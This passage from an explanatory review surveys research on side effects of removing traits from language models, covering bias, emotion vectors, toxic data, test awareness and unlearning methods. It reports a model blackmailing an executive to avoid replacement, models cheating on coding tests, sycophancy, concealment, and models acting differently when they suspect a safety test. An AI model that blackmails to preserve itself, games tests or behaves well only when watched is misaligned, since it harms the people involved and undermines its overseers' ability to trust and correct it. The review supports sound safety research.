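The base model leaned only slightly toward race in all three cases. The safety-trained model treated the ambiguous words as colors, but the names show that it could still represent race when the context was clear.

#### Putting race back

In the restoration test, the researchers took the activations for "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them into the 8B model, which lowered its bias from 97.3% to 71.2%. The link between "black" and weapons weakened most, from 90% to 57.5%, and the link with guilt weakened least, from 100% to 82.5%. Insertion worked best in the early layers and had little effect after layer 18 of 32, as one would expect if early layers determine a word's meaning and later layers use it.

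Fine-tuning on 431 examples that treated ambiguous uses of "black" and "white" as racial had a larger effect, reducing the model's implicit bias to 42.4%. But this is weaker evidence for the explanation, because some of the training answers also described unequal treatment of Black and white employees. The model may have learned to be careful about discrimination, not just to notice race. Some versions also became worse at following instructions. The version with all layers trained failed to give a clear answer in 16.8% of cases, compared with 0.7% before training.

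#### What the explanation leaves open

Nobody observed the safeguard directly. Sun and colleagues inferred that it had failed to respond from the model's weaker representation of race and its more biased answers. This inference is harder to accept because the 8B model still showed explicit bias in 61.1% of cases after safety training. Its safeguard apparently did little even when a question was openly about race, so it is unclear what restoring the representation triggered. The 70B model had a much better safeguard, but the restoration test did not use that model.

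Some of the bias that remained after the restoration might not be about race. A model that treats "black" as a color could pair it with "revolver" because many revolvers are black. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased if someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, which is a reasonable standard for harm to readers but doesn't show whether the model represented race or color.

Safety training may have created less of the bias than the scores suggest. Base models are not very good at following instructions, so their answers may be partly random, which would pull the implicit score toward 50%. Post-training would then have revealed some bias that was already there by making the model answer more consistently. This can't account for the different results with names or the effect of restoring race, so lost function probably explains part of the increase, though how much is unknown.

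#### Whether noticing race is enough

Experiments with other models also suggest that a model has to recognize a social question before it can correct its answer. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, gave word-association tests for 15 stereotypes to models with and without step-by-step reasoning. On a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (maximum bias), reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.1's average score from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.13, compared with 0.41 for GPT-4.1. Reasoning helped most with stereotypes about race and guilt and least with skin tone, perhaps because words such as "dark" and "light" have common meanings unrelated to people.

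But reasoning made almost no difference in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash or in Llama 3.3 70B. Either these models did not recognize the stereotypes even when they reasoned, or they recognized them and answered the same way.

Safeguards in newer models still depend on how obvious the problem is. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, asked seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to fill in the blank in sentences describing an unnamed person. When the choice was between racial groups, the models refused 13.6% of the prompts with negative descriptions but only 3.4% of those with positive ones. When they answered, they almost always chose the stereotype. Kumar and colleagues conclude that safety training redirects bias without removing it. But they did not test the same models before safety training, so their results can't show whether the training made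 any bias worse.

A model that notices race can also react badly. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) had models from OpenAI and Anthropic guess which of two urns a colored chip came from. The models also received a report about another chip from the same urn and had to estimate how reliable the person reporting it was. A report from someone rated 50% reliable is worthless, because that person is as likely to be wrong as right.

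In the model setup with the widest gap, the model treated the report as worthless in 46% of sessions when the prompt described the person as Black, and in 9% when it described the person as white. In their explanations, models often said that they were being impartial. Suppose a model considers both people 80% reliable whenever it makes a judgment. Its average estimate would then be

0.54 × 80% + 0.46 × 50% = 66%

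for the Black person and 77% for the white person. An audit that looked only at the sessions with a judgment would miss this difference. In fact, the models trusted Black people slightly more in those sessions.

Telling the models that reports are sometimes inaccurate roughly doubled how often they dismissed the reports. Showing them over repeated rounds whether each report had been true worked much better, and nearly eliminated the racial gap in trust in four of five setups. So developers who restore a model's awareness of race also need to check how that awareness affects the model's behavior.

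### Emotions that restrain a model

A developer who wants a confident assistant might try to make it less nervous. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied what this would do to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They use the term "functional emotions" for internal representations of emotion concepts that influence the model to act somewhat like a person with that emotion. They don't claim that the model feels anything.

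#### How the researchers found the emotions

For each of 171 emotion words, Sofroniew and colleagues had the model write short stories about a character feeling that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics, without using the word or its direct synonyms. They then averaged the activations in a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, skipping the beginning of each story, where the emotion might not be clear yet.

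Subtracting the average over all the emotions left a direction for what was distinctive about each one, called an emotion vector:

*v*(nervous) = average for nervous stories − average for all emotions.

Finally, they removed the main directions in which activations varied across emotionally neutral dialogues, because these probably reflected something other than emotion.

The resulting vectors responded to more than emotional words. For example, when the researchers changed only the dose in a user's message about taking a painkiller, from safe to dangerous, the emotion signals changed too.

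#### Blackmail

The researchers steered an early version of Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional scenario. The model plays an AI system at a company and learns from emails that another system will soon replace it. It also learns that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed him in 22% of runs.

| Emotion | Weakened | Unchanged | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
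| Calm | 66% | 22% | 0% |
| Desperate | 0% | 22% | 72% |

The changes were only 5% of the typical size of the model's activations. When "calm" was weakened, the model's reasoning became panicked, and in one run it described its situation as a choice between blackmail and death.

Steering the model away from "nervous" also made blackmail more common, but the model sounded confident and expressed few moral reservations. Without steering, it usually showed some concern about the ethics of blackmail even when it went ahead. The hidden function of nervousness may therefore have been to make the model hesitate before doing something harmful. If so, developers who trained it away to make the model sound more assured might also remove a restraint.

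Weakening "desperate" eliminated blackmail in this scenario, so not every unpleasant emotion protects against misconduct. Strengthening either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, which means developers can't use an emotion's pleasantness to predict whether it will make blackmail more or less likely.

The blackmail rate can also be misleading. When the researchers weakened "calm" twice as much, the model often emailed the whole company about the affair, which didn't count as blackmail but was little better. Strongly increasing "angry" had a similar effect.

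Steering against an emotion can also do more than remove it. If a model's nervousness signal is 2 and developers subtract 5, the resulting −3 may represent boldness rather than no nervousness. The experiment shows that moving the model away from nervousness can cause harm, but not how much harm its normal level of nervousness had been preventing. Erasing the component along the "nervous" vector would test this better because it would leave the signal at zero.

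#### Cheating and flattery

Emotion vectors also affected whether the model cheated on seven programming tasks it could not solve honestly. Cheating rose from about 5% when the researchers strongly weakened "desperate" to about 70% when they strongly amplified it. Over the same range for "calm", cheating fell from about 65% to 10%. Here, too, developers would want to weaken "desperate" but keep "calm".

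Strengthening "loving" made the model more sycophantic, while weakening it reduced sycophancy but made the model harsher. In one test, a user believed their paintings predicted disasters. The model called this ability a "profound gift" when "loving" was strengthened, and rejected the idea more bluntly than usual when it was weakened. Weakening "happy" or "calm" involved a similar trade-off.

This looks like a lost function if tact and flattery depend on the same representation of affection. But the unsteered model had already disagreed politely with the painter, so it could be both kind and honest. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest training models to disagree warmly, like a trusted adviser, which might reduce flattery without weakening the affection behind it.

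#### Training a model to hide emotion

Sofroniew and colleagues warn against simply penalizing a model's displays of negative emotion. The model might keep the underlying representations and learn only to conceal them, and this habit could spread to other kinds of secrecy or dishonesty. Even if the training did suppress the representations, the model might fail to recognize or respond to situations that call for concern. They are highly uncertain how best to train a model's emotions, but they suggest aiming for a balance and monitoring the model in use for unusually strong signals of emotions such as desperation.

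Some of their results show why such monitoring might help. When they strengthened "desperate", the model cheated more often, but one transcript they examined contained no clear sign of desperation, so someone reading only the text would have missed the emotion signal behind the cheating.

Post-training gave Sonnet 4.5 stronger emotional signals for "brooding" and "gloomy" and weaker ones for "playful" and "enthusiastic" than the base model had. Sofroniew and colleagues think this may come from training the model away from excessive enthusiasm and hostility. They did not test whether the change made the model safer.

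#### Whether these are really emotions

The vectors may represent situations instead of emotions. Peiris (2026) points out in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that people often describe situations in emotional language. A vector for "desperate" might therefore represent having few options left and become active whenever a task seemed impossible.

Peiris cites tests of destructive actions from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Strengthening positive emotions made such actions more common, while strengthening negative ones made them less common. This fits the idea that nervousness restrains a model. But a vector for the personality trait "perfectionist" had the same restraining effect as one for "paranoid". Peiris suggests that both may simply have put the model in a context where care was appropriate.

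A restraint is worth keeping whatever developers call it. But if Peiris is right, calming a model might change its tone without changing the representation that leads it to misbehave, and emotion monitors could miss misconduct that has no emotional counterpart. Peiris proposes checking episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed what it was doing. If the emotion signals stayed flat while the concealment signals were strong, the emotion vectors would be missing something important.

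### Toxic training data

Developers often filter insults and hate speech out of pretraining data. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that this made models produce less toxic text but also made them worse at identifying it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether toxic data could make toxicity easier to remove later.

They expected a rare concept to overlap more with other concepts inside a model. They measured a concept's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept,

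*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ·*v*ⱼ| over all *j* ≠ *i*,

where each *v* is a concept's direction with length 1. In a tiny model that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions, the entanglement of a rare pattern fell sharply as the researchers added more examples of it.

They then trained versions of Olmo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. Each version received the same amount of clean web text, plus enough posts from the forum 4chan to make up between 0% and 25% of its data. Simple classifiers detected toxicity somewhat more accurately from the activations of the model with the most 4chan data than from those of the model with none, which suggests that the model with the most 4chan data represented toxicity more clearly.

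Li and colleagues steered the models away from toxicity at three strengths. The table shows toxicity on a scale of 0 to 100 for two sets of prompts. The last column shows prediction loss on ordinary web text (lower is better).

| Pretraining data and steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no steering | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean, weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
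| Clean, medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean, strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic, no steering | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic, weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic, medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic, strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on toxic data was more toxic than the clean model, but with even weak steering of both, it was less toxic. Steering also appeared more precise in the model trained on toxic data. Weak steering of that model and medium steering of the clean model left almost the same toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, but prediction loss rose by only 0.03 in the former and by 0.12 in the clean model. Most of the extra damage in the clean model was therefore probably interference.

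In this case, the unwanted data seems to have given the model a more distinct representation of toxicity, which later steering could target with less damage to other abilities. The data didn't by itself make the model behave well, so removing it before training would have looked like a complete success to anyone who tested only the base model.

The benefit depended on the amount of toxic data and the method. With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% toxic data and rose again with more. Preference training reduced ToxiGen toxicity to 38.9 with clean data and 27.5 with 10% toxic data. With supervised fine-tuning, the scores were 39.3 and 37.6, so the toxic data made little difference.

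Strong steering also made the model trained on toxic data somewhat harder to jailbreak. Attacks succeeded in 38.5% of cases, compared with 46% for the clean model, but the test used only 200 prompts, so the difference could be due to chance. All these models were very small by current standards, and 4chan is an extreme source. Anyone who got the base model without the later correction would have a more toxic model than if the developers had filtered the data.

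### Awareness of being tested

Models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, which makes safety tests less reliable. Sofroniew and colleagues had to use an early version of Sonnet 4.5 for their blackmail experiment because the final version recognized the test so often that it didn't blackmail anyone. Developers may therefore want to weaken this awareness to find out how a model would treat real users.

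Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, tried this on three open models with 32 billion parameters each. They collected passages from the models' reasoning and trained a simple classifier on the models' activations to identify which passages mentioned the possibility of a test. The classifier was right 93% to 95% of the time, and its weights gave them a direction for test awareness.

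Developers who penalize bad reasoning that a model writes down can lose a warning sign, because the model may learn to hide its intentions and still misbehave. Abdelnabi and Salem therefore edited the models directly. They found the 800 rows of weights most aligned with the test-awareness direction, then added a multiple of that direction to those rows or subtracted it from them. This is similar to steering, but it changes the model's parameters.

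They gave the models 150 harmful tasks, such as forging a university transcript. Each task had one version with a real institution and another with an obviously invented one, such as "Test University". The table shows how often each model carried out the tasks that named real institutions.

| Model | Awareness weakened | Unchanged | Awareness strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | 28.8% | 36.2% | 56.3% |
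| DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen | 9.4% | 12.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3 | 41.8% | 20.1% | 22.2% |

Weakening test awareness made QwQ safer and may have made the DeepSeek model slightly safer. These models may have complied with harmful requests more often when they suspected a test because they treated the harm as imaginary. Test awareness was not protective in these models, so developers could weaken it without increasing compliance on these tasks.

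In Qwen3, however, harmful compliance doubled. This could be unmasking, in which Qwen3 had refused some requests only because it suspected a test, and the edit exposed how it would behave without that suspicion. Abdelnabi and Salem favor this explanation and warn that models can hide their true willingness to comply during safety audits. In an earlier set of tasks, Qwen3 had complied in 14.5% of cases where its reasoning mentioned a test and in 46.1% of the others, but Abdelnabi and Salem think this difference arose because the other tasks were less harmful.

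Other results fit unmasking less well. Strengthening suspicion left Qwen3's compliance about the same, though it should have produced more refusals if suspicion had been causing them. The unedited model also complied more often when the institution was obviously invented (37.5%), even though those requests looked more like tests. The edit that weakened awareness raised this rate to 68.0%.

Interference is another possible cause, because the edited weights may also have supported refusals. Abdelnabi and Salem allowed much larger edits when they weakened awareness than when they strengthened it, so the weakening edit could do more damage. Alternatively, the edit may have removed a useful function, if checking whether a request is a test helps Qwen3 infer what a user wants and whether the request is harmful.

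Testing the unedited Qwen3 with harmful requests realistic enough to avoid suspicion would help settle the question. If it carried out about 40% of them, the weakness was there before the edit. If it still carried out only about 20%, the edit probably caused it. Random edits of the same size to the same weights could then show whether any such edit would have weakened the refusals.

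## Predicting and limiting the damage

In most of these experiments, researchers discovered side effects only after causing them. Developers can look for some side effects before they change a model, choose a removal method that causes fewer, and test for the rest afterward.

### Before the removal

The PreUnlearn study could often use the texts chosen for unlearning to predict which passages the model would handle worse afterward. Measuring the model itself may also help. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) tested whether unlearning does more damage when the model's representations of the target and other subjects overlap, which the paper calls entanglement.

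They trained six models with 254 million parameters on the same Wikipedia articles but varied how strictly the training kept biology separate. They did this with selective gradient masking, which Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) had introduced in *Beyond Data Filtering*. The method reserves a few parameters in each layer for the target subject, and biology articles change only those. Training also switches the reserved parameters off for some of the other articles, so the model learns to do without them.

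Wybitul and colleagues then used three ordinary methods to make each model unlearn biology. For the same amount of forgetting, two of the methods did about a quarter as much damage to other subjects in the best-separated models as in the ordinary one. The third did about three-quarters as much, a difference that could be due to chance. Because the articles and methods were the same throughout, this is good evidence that entanglement increases the damage. But the experiment doesn't fully separate interference from lost function, because training without their biology parameters may also have made the models rely on biology less.

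Developers can't easily separate two subjects within a finished model, but they can measure how much the subjects overlap by comparing the model's activations for texts on each. High overlap may be a reason to choose a milder removal. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) reports that when researchers made image generators unlearn horses, some of the generators also produced worse pictures of donkeys and zebras. The damage increased with both the overlap and the strength of the removal.

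Developers can't tell from overlap alone whether one ability depends on another. To look for dependence, they could temporarily steer the model away from the target behavior and run their safety tests. If a safeguard fails, it may depend on the behavior, or it may only share a direction with it. Either way, developers would know to investigate before making a permanent change.

### Blocking harmful weight changes

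Most unlearning methods train on a retain set to repair damage as they go. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, argue that it is better to avoid the damage, because pretraining has already tuned the weights so finely that repairs are expensive. Their technique, Disruption Masking, keeps only the weight changes that do not oppose the retained loss. If *f*ᵢ is the forget gradient for parameter *i* and *r*ᵢ is the retain gradient, the step for that parameter is

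*ηf*ᵢ if *f*ᵢ and *r*ᵢ have opposite signs, and 0 otherwise.

(The paper requires the *same* sign because its unlearning gradient points the opposite way from the forget gradient used here.)

In the earlier two-parameter example, the forget gradient was (3, 1), the retain gradient was (1, −2) and the step size was 0.1. Only the second parameter's gradients have opposite signs, so only that parameter changes, and the step shrinks from (0.3, 0.1) to (0, 0.1).

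- The forget loss rises by 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 instead of 1.0.
- The retained loss falls by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 instead of rising by 0.1.

The model forgets only a tenth as much per step, so developers need more steps or larger ones. The earlier corrected step, (0.28, 0.14), causes far more forgetting because a benefit from one parameter can cancel harm from the other. But the progress report *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective* says that a similar correction helped less than Disruption Masking in tests.

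Neither approach protects an ability that the retain set leaves out. In the earlier example, such an ability has a gradient of (2, 1), and the masked step raises its loss by 0.1, as much as it raises the forget loss. Sondej and colleagues compare signs with a running average of the retain gradients, which covers more than the latest few examples but still only those in the retain set.

The full method, MUDMAN, also trains a copy of the model to relearn the target and uses that copy to find which weights to change. In tests on models with 14 million to about a billion parameters, the researchers rejected any run that did too much damage, then retrained the models on the target. Models treated with MUDMAN resisted this relearning 40% better than those treated with an earlier method, TAR. Disruption Masking accounted for most of the improvement.

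### Removing only what is specific to the target

Blocking harmful changes to individual weights still allows some damage to other knowledge. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, made a small Llama model unlearn that the capital of France is Paris. This also weakened its knowledge that the capital of Spain is Madrid, 84% as much as it weakened the French fact. They then used a fact about Italy to predict which changes would do harm. When they blocked changes to individual weights, the damage to the Spanish fact was 33% as large as the effect on a paraphrase of the French one. When they blocked changes to whole rows and columns of the weight matrix, it was 5% as large.

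Their method, CIR, works on the numbers from which training computes each weight change. These are the activations *a* that enter a layer and the gradients that come back from its output. CIR finds the main directions *u*ᵢ that the activations have in common across many texts and removes them:

*a*′ = *a* − Σ(*a*·*u*ᵢ)*u*ᵢ.

It does the same to the gradients, then computes the weight change from what is left.

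Suppose the question about France produces the activations (5, 1) and the one about Spain produces (5, 0), where the first number represents "a question about a capital". If the gradients are alike, a weight change based on (5, 1) affects each fact in proportion to the inner product of its activations with (5, 1), which is 26 for France and 25 for Spain. Once CIR removes the shared first number, the change is based on (0, 1), and the inner products fall to 1 and 0. The effect on the French fact is smaller, but developers can take a larger step without affecting the Spanish one.

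Sondej and Yang tested CIR on hazardous biology and cybersecurity facts in Llama 3.1 8B. They stopped unlearning when the prediction loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%, then retrained the model on other facts of the same kind to see whether the forgotten ones returned. In the latest version of the paper, from November 2025, CIR reduced accuracy after retraining 80 times as much as the better of two rival methods on biology, and 30 times as much on cybersecurity. The rivals were allowed to raise the loss by up to 3%.

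These ratios are so large partly because the rival methods had almost no lasting effect. Accuracy on four-option questions can fall by at most 75 points before it reaches the level of guessing, so a ratio of 80 implies that the better rival's lasting reduction in biology accuracy was probably less than one point. Wikipedia text is also a weak test of side effects here, because a model could lose much of its knowledge of harmless virology, where damage is most likely, with little change in its average loss on Wikipedia.

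CIR's precision may also explain why its effects last. In 50 unlearning runs, forgetting that occurred before the loss rose by 0.1% mostly survived retraining, while later forgetting was usually reversible. Sondej and Yang think retraining easily repairs general representations because they also appear in the new training texts. If so, developers may be able to make removal both precise and durable.

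#### From facts to behaviors

Behaviors are harder to isolate than facts. CIR treats whatever is common across texts as irrelevant to the target, but Sondej and Yang point out that the representations behind a tendency such as deceptiveness may also be common. Excluding those directions from the unlearning update could then protect the behavior that developers want to remove.

*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) adapts the idea to knowledge, sycophancy and harmful answers about animal abuse. It weakens the common directions instead of deleting them, and pairs each unwanted answer with a harmless one in a similar context. It first trains a temporary add-on that brings out the behavior, because the method can't target a behavior the model isn't showing.

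RepSelect and five other methods were tested at the same limit on general damage. After retraining, RepSelect's reduction in the probability of unwanted answers was 4 to 40 times that of the next best method, and its general knowledge scores stayed within 1–2% of the original. But its absolute results were much weaker for behaviors than for knowledge. In Llama 3.1 8B, retraining raised the average probability of the words in hazardous biology answers only from 1.7% to 3.3%. For harmful answers about animals, the average rose from 12.8% to 17.8%, only about 13% below the level without unlearning.

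### Filtering the pretraining data

Developers who train their own models can try to keep unwanted knowledge out from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts related to biological threats from the data before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. They first searched for documents containing at least two keywords from a list. In the two-stage version, a small language model then checked those documents and put the harmless ones back.

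The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The strictest version relied on keywords alone and removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, yet the models did no worse on tests unrelated to biology. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats. Because filtering happens before training, it avoids the interference that comes from editing a finished model.

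Filtering can still remove too much data. Shilov and colleagues note that when the classifier caught 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that losing so much data may affect a model in ways that standard tests don't detect. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as open questions whether filtering one subject harms abilities in another, and how well filtering works when harmful and useful skills are closely connected, as in hacking and computer security.

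#### More precise filters

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the neighboring subject to protect. A document about cell biology may contain only one paragraph on medicine, so they removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. For the same loss of medical knowledge, this did less damage to biology than removing whole documents did.

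Filtering tokens rather than whole documents mattered more as the models grew. At the largest size, 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model needed about 1/7,000 of the computation to match the token-filtered model's performance on medical text, and about 1/30 to match the document-filtered model's. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams but showed no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects.

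Rathi and Radford also tested whether unwanted knowledge has a hidden function, since a model might need to understand a dangerous subject to recognize which questions to refuse. The models trained without medical text learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. Knowing medicine was apparently unnecessary for this kind of refusal, although refusing a whole subject is easier than telling its harmful questions from its harmless ones.

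Selective gradient masking is another way to handle imperfect labels. It reserves some parameters for the target knowledge, and developers set them to zero after training, which removes most of that knowledge. Target texts that the labels missed still tend to change mainly those parameters. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, this method removed more biology knowledge than filtering did at the same level of general knowledge, but training took about 6% more computation.

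#### Where filtering falls short

A model can still use hazardous information that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when given a passage containing the answer. Filtering may also be easier to reverse than the 300 million tokens suggest. In *DETER* (2026), a model trained without medical text caught up with an unfiltered one on medical articles after only 100,000 tokens of further training. The two experiments covered different subjects and measured different things, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

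O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts but not for broad tendencies such as toxicity. This is consistent with the experiment in which toxic pretraining data made later steering more precise.

### Looking for side effects after the removal

A test can find only the losses that someone thought to test for. MNEME, which Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Reviving Your MNEME*, instead looks for changes inside the model:

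1. The researchers run about 200 million tokens of general text through the original and the changed model and record the activations in one layer of each.
2. They train a small network to describe both sets of activations with a shared list of about 100,000 features. It may use only about 100 features at a time. If *z* is the list of feature strengths, it reconstructs the original activations as *zD*₁ and the changed ones as *zD*₂.
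3. They compare how much each feature contributes to the two reconstructions. A feature with a large row in *D*₁ and a small one in *D*₂ has become weaker.
4. A language model reads the texts that activate each feature most strongly and names its subject.

Kassem and colleagues used representation misdirection to remove hazardous knowledge from three models, then checked MNEME's predictions against the general knowledge subjects in which scores had dropped. The predictions were correct 96%, 98% and 92% of the time, compared with 47% for random guesses, although the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 95%. GPT-4o's predictions, based only on the subject of the unlearning, were also much less accurate than MNEME's.

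The other tests were less convincing. In a model fine-tuned on insecure code, MNEME classified 92.2% of subjects correctly but found only 63% of the damaged ones. After ordinary fine-tuning that weakened a model's safety, it identified 92.9% of the harmful changes, slightly fewer than GPT-4o's 94.1%. Judging by the scores, every item in that last test was a real side effect, so flagging everything would have scored 100%.

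MNEME also can't show what caused a change, and general text may contain too few examples of a rare ability. In particular, it could miss a lost function. In the hypothetical model that refused requests by adding two signals, MNEME might show that the violence signal had disappeared, as the developers intended. But the refusal check itself would be unchanged, so MNEME might not reveal that the safeguard no longer worked.

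#### Why rare losses escape tests

Even a test of the right ability can miss a failure that happens rarely. Suppose that a removal makes the model fail in a fraction *p* of conversations. The probability that *n* independent runs include no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

If developers see no failures in *n* runs, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs. At that failure rate, a model that handles a million conversations a day would fail 1,000 times a day. Many of the tests in the experiments above used 200 or 300 prompts, so even a perfect score would leave room for a failure rate of 1% to 1.5%.

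Detecting an increase in a rare failure takes even more runs. If the original model fails once in 1,000 runs and the changed model fails twice in 1,000, developers need about 23,500 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. The runs also have to be independent and resemble real use. Developers who run one prompt 3,000 times learn almost nothing about how often the model fails on other prompts.

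A hidden function may be a safeguard that is needed only occasionally, so random testing can miss its loss. Suppose a safeguard is needed in 1 of every 10,000 conversations and, after developers remove some other behavior, it fails in half of those. The overall failure rate is 1 in 20,000, so random testing would take about 60,000 runs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. If developers create the dangerous situation directly, five runs have a 97% chance of finding one, but they have to guess which situation to create.

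### Which measures help against lost function

| Measure | Interference | Lost function |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring overlap beforehand | Suggests where to expect damage | Doesn't show whether anything depends on the target |
| Disruption Masking | Reduces damage to abilities in the retain set | Can protect the function only by leaving some of the target in place |
| CIR and RepSelect | Reduce damage to whatever shares common directions with the target | Don't help if the function relies on what is specific to the target |
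| Filtering pretraining data | Avoids damage from editing, but may remove useful text | Helps only if the model can learn another way to do the same job |
| MNEME | Can find unexpected changes | May miss a safeguard that has lost its input |
| Tests of specific dangerous situations | Can find the damage | Can find the damage |

More precise methods could even cause more lost function than suppression does, because they remove more of what is specific to the target.

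Filtering the training data could help. A finished model may rely on a trait just because the trait was available during training, and without it the model might have learned the same ability another way. But if an ability requires the missing knowledge, as warning people not to mix bleach with acid does, filtering prevents the model from learning that ability.

Developers who find that unlearning a trait also removed a useful function can restore the trait, suppress only its visible effects, or train a replacement. To train a replacement, they can add retain data that teaches the model to do the same job without the trait. They would then need to test the replacement in situations outside its training data, since the original trait may have worked as a safeguard in more situations.

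## How far the medical comparison holds

Developers can't search for a hidden function behind every trait they want to change. *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) proposes a rule of thumb, inspired by evolutionary medicine, for deciding when to be especially careful. The rule was meant for human enhancement, which means improving a healthy body, for example with a drug that strengthens memory.

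### Why evolution hasn't already made the change

People understand the body poorly, and even ordinary medical treatments often backfire. Bostrom and Sandberg therefore suggest that anyone with an apparently good idea for improving the body should ask "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" If evolution could easily have made the change, the change may have a hidden drawback. The same question applies to removing a trait. In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (2021), Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe compare the question to G. K. Chesterton's advice that a reformer who sees no use for a fence across a road should find out what it is for before clearing it away.

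Bostrom and Sandberg accept three kinds of answer as reasons to think that a change could be safe.

The tradeoffs may have changed since the trait evolved. Blood that clots quickly helped people when wounds were common, but dangerous clots are now the greater concern. Bostrom and Sandberg gave low-dose aspirin, which reduces clotting, as an example of a sensible change. However, a large trial published in 2018 found that daily aspirin caused more serious bleeding in healthy older people without significantly reducing cardiovascular disease, and the 2021 version of the argument no longer uses the example. Even a plausible change therefore needs to be tested. A language model's tradeoffs change with its setting. A chatbot for the public may need to refuse questions about lethal doses of a drug, but a hospital that gives the same model only to its pharmacists already controls who can ask.

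People may also want something other than what evolution favored. Contraception reduces the number of children people have, which explains both why the body has no off switch for fertility and why people want one. Bostrom and Sandberg add that we should be able to name the evolutionary disadvantage of a change and be willing to accept it. If we can't think of one, the change may have a harmful effect that nobody has noticed. For example, mice engineered to have better memories also became more sensitive to pain. Removing the padding from a model's long-winded answers is more like contraception, because developers know they are giving up some approval from the people who compare answers.

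Finally, evolution may have been unable to make the change. It works in small steps and can get stuck when each step makes things worse, even if a large change would help. Bostrom and Sandberg's example is the appendix, which may have survived because a smaller appendix becomes inflamed more easily, though Nesse doubts this. Digesting milk as an adult is a clearer case. That ability has spread only in the last 5,000 to 10,000 years, too recently to reach everyone, and people without it can take lactase pills.

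Reinforcement learning can get stuck too, because it can reward only what a model already tries. In the experiment by He and colleagues, Qwen3-4B kept cheating even though ordinary reinforcement learning penalized cheating, so the persistence of the behavior was not evidence that it served a useful function.

If people understand a trait well and none of these answers fits, Bostrom and Sandberg expect changing it to fail or backfire. If people don't understand the trait, they advise caution unless there is other evidence of safety, such as a long record of safe use.

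Critics say the rule assumes that evolution produces the best possible design. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the rule looks for ways in which evolution falls short, and that overestimating evolution would only produce more false alarms. This defense is reasonable, but a false alarm can deprive a patient of a useful treatment, or let a model keep misleading its users while developers look for a function that doesn't exist.

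### What keeps a trait in place

To apply the rule to a model, developers have to ask why training produced the trait or failed to remove it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats a model as a collection of "cognitive patterns", or computations that influence what it does. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns that lead to rewarded actions, including actions the developers didn't intend to reward.

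Suppose ten automatic tests score a model's programs, but one of them expects a wrong answer. A program that deliberately gives that wrong answer passes all ten tests, while a correct program passes only nine, so training encourages the model to cheat even though this makes the program worse for the user. If the developers later delete the faulty test, both kinds of program pass all nine remaining tests. Cheating then no longer raises the score, but it doesn't lower it either, so the habit can persist through further training without serving any function.

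Natural selection also favors something other than what people want, but the reproduction it favors overlaps a lot with health. An animal has to find food, fight off infections and escape predators before it can reproduce, so a trait that helps it reproduce often helps it stay alive. A training score covers only the situations that developers include and the qualities they measure, so a behavior can raise the score a lot without being useful anywhere else.

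A useless organ uses up food, so selection tends to shrink it over many generations. In a standard language model, producing a word takes about the same computation whether or not a particular trait is active, so a useless trait can remain while using little extra computation. This difference is a second reason why a trait's persistence is weaker evidence of a useful function in a model than in an animal.

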